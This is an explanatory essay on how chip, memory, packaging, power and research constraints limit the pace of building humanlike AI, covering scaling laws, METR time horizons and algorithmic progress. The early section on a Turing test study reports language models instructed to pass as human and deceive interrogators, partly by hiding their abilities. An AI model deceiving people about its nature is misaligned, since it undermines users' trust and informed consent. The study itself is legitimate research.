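# How hardware and research restrictions limit the speed of building humanlike AI

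## What counts as humanlike AI, and what it means for a constraint to bind

Engineers train a modern AI system by having a computer adjust billions of numbers inside a program until the program's outputs come close to what the engineers want. Training takes a great deal of computing power, and so do the trial runs before it and everyday use afterwards. The work happens in data centres full of specialised chips, and the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Governments have begun to restrict who may buy those chips and to regulate the largest training runs, and some researchers and executives have called for a slowdown or a pause. How much all this delays humanlike AI depends on which humanlike ability people have in mind and whether the input in short supply is the one that limits progress, and people often leave both vague.

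### Turing's forecast and the conversation test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing addressed both what counts as humanlike AI and what hardware it might require. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place. He predicted that around 2000, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

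The storage figure came from a rough argument. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing inclined to the low end and supposed that only a small fraction of it serves the higher kinds of thinking. He thought engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ digits, and that the machines of his day probably needed no extra speed. Engineering would still have to advance, but he expected it to keep up, and he saw the problem as mainly one of programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that some sixty people working at that rate could finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. To get there faster, he proposed programming a simple "child machine" and then teaching it.

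*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports the first system to pass the standard three-party form of the test. The study recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then picked the human. Two recent language models, GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Llama-3.1-405B from Meta, were tested with two sets of instructions. One did little more than tell the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The other also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who is keen on internet culture, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as baselines. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which the interrogator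 took the AI system for the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over the real person significantly more often than chance. Turing set a lower threshold, asking only that interrogators be wrong at least 30% of the time. In the pooled results, GPT-4.5 and Llama met that threshold even without the persona, though not in the results for undergraduates alone.

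Jones and Bergen read the transcripts and found that many people had picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI system, so its 23% need not mean that some judges were careless. They also concede that longer games, expert judges or prizes for accuracy might make the test harder to pass. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later test in Finnish that gives weaker evidence in the same direction. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is too small to rule out that judges do moderately better than chance.

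Turing's prediction was about 25 years too early, and his hardware estimate looks low. Llama-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which fill more than 3,000 times the storage he allowed even at eight binary digits each. A smaller model might also pass, so Llama's size is not a minimum. Still, the teaching method that eventually avoided the programming problem uses far more hardware than he thought necessary.

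### From conversation to work

A five-minute chat tests little of what people do for a living. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human, and the model was instructed to adopt a persona without expansive knowledge of the world. A system can therefore pass partly by hiding ability. It also doesn't have to keep a project going for days or notice that yesterday's work was wrong.

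AI learned to seem human in conversation before it could match skilled people at practical work. In the spring of 2025, GPT-4.5 was beating real people at seeming human, while OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models at practical work, succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person just under two hours. Since AI has already met the conversational goal, the open question is how soon it can meet the goal for work. From here on, humanlike AI mainly means a system that matches skilled professionals at long tasks.

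### The time horizon

The best-known yardstick for such tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from one second to 30 hours of work. They set AI agents the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's record:

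p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. So h, the 50% time horizon, is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, the same curve gives the agent a 20% chance on tasks five times longer than h.

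The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The odds of success also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

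Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and they were running out of such tasks.

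METR answered on 20 November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a second-hand account that draws on MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When the models were asked to design new evaluations for AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

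The trend is more reliable than any single time-horizon estimate. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times and changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

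Whether benchmark hours correspond to hours at work is more contentious. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and biased. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The writer Ramez Naam makes the most concrete challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. In that data, models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after Naam's adjustment) and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the benchmark imply tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

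Part of that gap probably comes from whose time is measured. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors tasks from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the company figures count insiders' time, adjusting for this leaves a gap of roughly twofold to eightfold. Messiness may explain much of the rest, since agents also do worse on tasks without clear feedback. Horizons are therefore a fair measure of the pace of progress on well-specified software work, but a poor guide to how close any system is to replacing a professional.

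### Compute and its three uses

Compute means the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems, or the hardware that supplies it. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measure the speed of hardware. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express the combined computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a common data-centre processor) that would have the same computing power.

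An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision typically used in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, ten thousand H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five thousand would take 200 days to do the same, so a shortage of chips can delay a training run without preventing it.

Developers use compute in three ways. *Training compute* goes into the final run that produces a model, and it matters because of scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as training grows. *Experimental compute* goes into trial runs and tests that do not produce a released model. *Inference compute* runs the finished model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. Many chips can do all three jobs, but not at once, so a surge in customer demand can leave less compute for research even if the research budget is unchanged.

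### Real constraints and binding ones

A constraint binds if relaxing it slightly would speed up progress. An imaginary laboratory has ten researchers and 1,200 chips. Each researcher designs two experiments a week, and each experiment occupies 100 chips for a week. The researchers produce 20 designs a week but the chips can run only 12, so the chips are the binding constraint.

| Chips | Researchers | Designs per week | Runs the chips allow | Experiments completed |
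|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,320 | 10 | 20 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1,200 | 11 | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| 2,400 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 20 |

Adding 10% more chips yields 10% more experiments, but adding 10% more researchers only lengthens the queue. Researchers are still a real constraint, since the laboratory would complete nothing without them, but that constraint does not bind. The last row shows that relieving one constraint can make another bind. Doubling the chips to 2,000 raises output by only two thirds because the laboratory runs out of designs, and after that only more researchers help.

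Legal limits work the same way. A compute cap of 10²⁷ FLOP per training run does not constrain a developer whose largest planned run is 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would bind if the developer planned a run more than ten times larger. Turing's forecast drew a similar distinction, since he considered hardware a real constraint but programming the binding one.

Real laboratories are more flexible than the example, because researchers short of chips can design smaller experiments or write more efficient code. Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution. When it is above zero, two constraints can bind at once to different degrees, and it is then useful to ask how much loosening one of them would speed up progress.

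*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's own index of model capability has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that assist the researchers. So progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute, though more chips might have sped it up further. The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

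Four kinds of evidence bear on how strongly a constraint binds.

- **Prices and rationing:** when chip rents climb and firms cap their customers' use, buyers want more compute than suppliers can provide.
- **Firms' spending choices:** a developer that puts its next billion dollars into chips, when it could have hired, is betting that chips hold it back more.
- **Natural experiments:** an outside event, such as an export ban, cuts the supply of chips to some developers and spares others, and analysts compare what the two groups go on to build.
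- **Estimated models:** economists fit an equation for research output to past data, then calculate how much progress would change with more or less compute.

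## How much of AI progress comes from more computing power

More training compute improves language models so predictably that developers can forecast a large training run's results from a series of small ones. Better methods and data also improve models, without requiring more chips. A chip shortage would slow progress even if these other improvements continued, but it would slow it far more if they also depend on compute.

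### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give it with these constants:

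L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the amount of data grows. No amount of training can bring the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens uses about C = 6 × N × D FLOP. Two of the six are a multiplication and an addition used to make the prediction, and the other four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

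Hoffmann's rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, so training a model with N parameters takes 120 × N² FLOP. By this rule, the earlier example run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with 540 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens. The table compares that run with one a tenth the size and one ten times larger.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
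|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 170 billion | 3.4 trillion | 1.879 | 0.189 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 540 billion | 10.8 trillion | 1.824 | 0.134 |
| 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1,700 billion | 34 trillion | 1.785 | 0.095 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, so halving that loss takes roughly a hundred times as much compute. Steady improvement from added compute therefore requires compute to keep multiplying.

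Lower loss matters because models' abilities tend to improve with it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% correct to about 69%.

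### Effective compute

If new methods let a developer match last year's model with a third of the compute, each chip can do work that would have taken three chips a year ago. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 4.1 × 3 = 12.3-fold a year.

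Abilities rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so it makes sense to measure pace on a log scale, where every doubling counts the same. The last column below gives the pace that would remain if training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving as before.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Pace left with training compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
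| 1.5× | 6.2× | 22% |
| 3× | 12.3× | 44% |
| 6× | 24.6× | 56% |
| 10× | 41× | 62% |

So the cost of a freeze depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and also on whether they really would keep improving as before.

Effective compute is a poor measure for models that learn from the output of larger models, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up with less compute, but it requires a larger model that has already been trained.

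### How fast algorithms improve

The standard historical estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, which means it doubled every eight months and rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues obtained this estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by fitting a scaling law to hundreds of models, assuming that efficiency grows exponentially with the calendar year.

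*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) later used a different method to estimate that progress not explained by compute was equivalent to multiplying compute about sixfold each year. It placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks, and then examined three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and data, so differences in their capability reflect compute. Within these families, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the leading models, capability also rose by about 0.297 units a year that compute could not explain, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6. But each family had only four models, and separately the families gave estimates of fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold, with uncertainty ranging from no progress to fiftyfold.

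Epoch AI's survey of such estimates found error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 estimate, guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year when training after the main run is included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

The statistical estimates may also be biased. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. A firm with excellent methods may succeed with a modest dataset, and the analysis then underestimates the effect of data and overestimates progress over time. Experiments that hold methods fixed put the exponent on data at around 0.37 (revised up from Hoffmann's 0.28 in a later re-analysis), whereas the 2024 fit has about 0.04. The logarithmic rate of progress is calculated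 by dividing by this exponent, so the estimate might be nine times too high, and threefold a year would become about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass and isn't sure of the direction of the bias, since the firms with the most data may also have the best methods, in which case the true rate is higher than the estimate.

Compute seems to matter more for frontier models than any of these averages suggest. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. In their data, the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times as efficient. The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Their calculation starts with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained with about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, and ends with GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Using 5,000 times Llama's compute would have required more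 than a million H100s running for 100 days, which is more than any developer had at the time. But even if compute grew only 500-fold, it would account for three quarters of the combined gain on a log scale.

The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold over the same period. A developer short of chips can therefore use better methods to reach a level that others have already passed, but advancing the frontier has taken more compute.

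### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, in which they removed one improvement at a time from a model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The model was a small Transformer, a design from 2017 that processes all the tokens in a passage at once and is used in almost all current language models. They varied features such as how the model encodes word order and the rule that adjusts its parameters. Most of the changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

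They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads tokens one at a time. At small scale, all the changes together produced a 7.9× gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokens and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, raised the total to about 76×, still leaving a gap of about 290×.

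To see whether scale could fill the gap, the team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. As compute (C) increased, the loss above the floor fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers. These rates imply that the Transformer's compute advantage at equal loss grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The measured advantage was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one, and the team extrapolates it to 77× at 2017 compute levels.

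A Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Those refinements reduce the compute needed for training by a similar factor at every size.

The other gain that grows with scale comes from dividing the compute budget better between parameters and tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended very large models trained on relatively little text. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of a notable model in 2023, Kaplan's formula gives 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's rule gives 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, switching to his rule is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.7 at that size, and by more in larger runs.

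| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| More tokens per parameter | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total (after rounding) | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes. That share is of the gain they could reconstruct, which is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

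If they are right, growth in compute made training runs larger and also made a couple of existing ideas more valuable every year, which showed up in the usual statistics as new algorithmic progress. Had compute stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency might have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year in the full reconstruction. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar calculation at 10¹⁸ FLOP, using an earlier version of the results, and finds that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven.

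Without growth in compute, algorithms would have improved between a third and a half as fast, measured on a log scale. Freezing compute growth would therefore slow AI progress much more than the lost compute alone would. Training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.1-fold, so a freeze that didn't affect algorithms would preserve 34% of the pace of AI progress. If the freeze also slowed algorithms to this extent, only 12–19% would remain.

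*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two formulas for AI capability. Forecasters usually assume that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme case where compute limits the gains from better algorithms, capability equals min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, so if compute stays fixed at T, capability cannot exceed T².

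These numbers are uncertain because they extrapolate from LSTM runs of at most about 10¹⁷ FLOP to a 2023 budget some 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's essay calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic, which seems fair. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% and held the LSTM and Transformer curves at their measured values for 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and almost none scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Earlier experiments gave mixed results. One study of speech models found that Transformers scale better than LSTMs, while other work found that changing the architecture barely alters the exponent.

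The estimate may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues give mixture-of-experts models a constant 2× advantage, but Forethought cites two later studies that put it at 7× and 20× in large runs and find that it grows with compute.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year with more compute but no new ideas. The developer's algorithmic efficiency would grow 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, over which the design has a constant 2× advantage. A high historical rate is therefore weak evidence that researchers will keep finding improvements at that rate, with or without more chips.

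### What a small budget still allows

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful for developers short of chips, concluding that limits on hardware may slow progress but can't stop it. It divides advances into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, it estimates that the Transformer gave a gain of 20–50× and mixture-of-experts 7–11×, and it classes both as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent techniques, rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and layer normalization (which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range), gave about 1.7× each.

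Their own experiments only partly support the division. They trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger. An advance that is truly independent of compute should not lose half its benefit when the model roughly doubles in size. The compute-dependent techniques did better in the larger model. Sparse attention, which lets each token consult only some of the earlier ones, nearly doubled the compute the smaller model needed and made almost no difference to the larger one. The experiments covered only two model sizes and stopped training at 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000, so it's hard to say whether either trend would continue.

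The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the biggest gains came from changes that work best at scale, and that smaller gains are available to anyone. The practical question is how much the smaller gains add up to, and better data may contribute more to them than better algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explain most of the progress credited to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't settle this with their experiments because they scored every model on the same kind of text it had trained on.

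Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public body of text from each stage between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, switching to the newest text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching to the newest recipe as much as using 3.7 times. Moving from the oldest pair to the newest gave a 1.57-fold gain per year.

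This comes close to directly measuring progress at fixed compute. Even the oldest recipe was a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't inflate the result. On a log scale, 1.57-fold is about two fifths of the pace in the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a similar reduction, although Patel and Han also left out some known improvements, such as better ways of splitting text into tokens.

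Those gains may not carry over to large models. Small models have limited capacity and benefit from carefully chosen text, while large ones can learn from almost any useful text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data became less helpful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. That would make better data most valuable to the developers with the fewest chips. The supply of such data is finite, however, since most newer datasets are better selections from the same web crawl.

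A long compute shortage could also change what researchers look for. Developers with fast-growing budgets have had good reason to prefer methods that work best at scale. Sanderson and colleagues expect that if budgets stopped growing, more work would go into methods that get more out of each FLOP. Past progress on small budgets may therefore understate what researchers would achieve if large budgets were unavailable. Economists disagree about whether extra research effort can make up for missing compute.

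### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from training that the scaling law above doesn't cover. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Both the training and the reasoning use compute to generate text, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as a 500-token answer.

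This changes which models are worth training. According to Patel and Han, leading developers now use up to 100 times more tokens per parameter than Hoffmann's rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At that ratio, 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would pay for 54 billion parameters and 108 trillion tokens. Hoffmann's formula gives this model a loss of 1.830, barely worse than the 1.824 of the 540-billion-parameter model, and each token it writes costs a tenth as much. (That stretches the formula well past Hoffmann's data, and good text on that scale would be hard to find.)

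The new methods have produced large gains so far. Epoch AI's essay reports an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that early reasoning models improved on hard science and mathematics questions by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year, developers would have needed about 20 months to get the same improvement from larger training runs. Part of the tradeoff was that the models cost much more to run.

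Scores on broader measures of capability also began rising faster around the same time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Every model that set a new high after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But the change in slope came several months before the first reasoning models, and the method used to find it wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

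A given stock of chips can also support more AI reasoning each year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold.

The method used to train reasoning models probably wouldn't have worked much earlier, although these models may look like the best counterexample to the idea that progress needs larger training runs. A model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and Millidge argues that reinforcement learning took off partly because the underlying models had become good enough to solve some by chance. Forethought adds that small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. It also says that nobody has measured how the gain from this method varies with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for earlier methods.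 The evidence that reasoning depends on scale is only suggestive.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, warned in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that AI progress may slow once reinforcement learning has expanded to use all the available compute. It also guessed that AI progress would slow two or three years after growth in compute does. If so, anyone who judges a chip restriction by the models released a year later will underestimate its effect.

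## How fast chips, memory and electric power can be supplied

AI improves steadily only if compute keeps multiplying, so its progress depends partly on how fast factories, builders and power companies can expand. According to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a little faster than the estimated 4.1-fold for all notable models. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown half as fast since 2024. Developers have covered the difference by giving each training run a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

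### From silicon to a working chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips but don't manufacture them. They send their designs to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon. For the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

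Each wafer yields many logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. A logic die works so fast that it sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so an AI chip also has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC joins the dies and memory on a thin layer of silicon containing short, dense wires, a step called advanced packaging. Other firms then mount the finished packages on circuit boards and build the boards into servers and racks, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes.

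Chip production is fairly quick once the factories exist. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Expanding the factories takes far longer. ASML delivers a lithography machine 12 to 18 months after the order, and the buyer needs more time to install it and get good output from it. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing plant takes about two years and a new leading-edge plant takes four to five.

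The scarcest component has changed as suppliers have expanded. In late 2024 and early 2025, it was packaging. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. As packaging capacity grew, memory ran short. Newer chips have much more memory, with 288 gigabytes on Nvidia's B300 compared with 141 on the earlier H200. The four big American chip designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

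Epoch AI calculates that those four designers used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers, and infers that packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. The shares alone are weak evidence, because AI is almost the only use for HBM and this kind of packaging, so AI firms would take nearly all of both even if there were plenty. It is more convincing that all three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and that customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its lithography machines. Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

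Because AI used only a small share of logic wafers, AI chip designers who wanted more in 2025 could outbid the makers of phones and laptops instead of waiting for a new plant. That becomes harder as AI takes up more of TSMC's output. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

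| Stage | Main suppliers | Time needed to expand | Recent shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | 12–18 months for delivery | Memory buyers offered to pay for machines |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced output | 2 years to upgrade a plant, 4–5 to build one | Mild in 2025, likely to worsen |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | New production lines | Severe since 2025, likely to last through 2027 |
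| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | Severe in late 2024 and early 2025, then easier |

Shipments of AI chips are still growing even though memory makers are sold out. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are also more powerful, the computing power shipped doubled to two million H100-equivalents. Memory supply still limits how fast total shipments can grow, and buyers would take more if they could.

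### Buildings and grid connections

A finished chip needs a building that can power and cool it. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it needs about 1,700 watts when its share of the server, network and cooling is included. At that rate, a gigawatt supports about 590,000 H100s. The amount of computing that new chips do with the same electricity has grown by about 40% a year.

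An ordinary large data centre takes one to two years to build, and one that draws a gigawatt takes about 2.1 years. The fastest build on record is Colossus, in Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) finished in 122 days. Its successor, Colossus 2, is the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site held it with the equivalent of 80,000 H100s.

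The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for computing capacity, which doubles every seven months. The ratio between the two rates, 1.43, is close to the yearly gain in chip efficiency. Efficiency therefore supplies some of the growth in computing capacity, but most of it requires more electricity.

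Utilities plan for much slower growth than that. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centres and about 5 gigawatts of connected capacity in 2024. Dominion, its main electricity provider, expected that load to quadruple over 15 years, or grow about 10% a year. AI companies were then discussing 5-gigawatt campuses, each of which would use about as much power as the whole hub.

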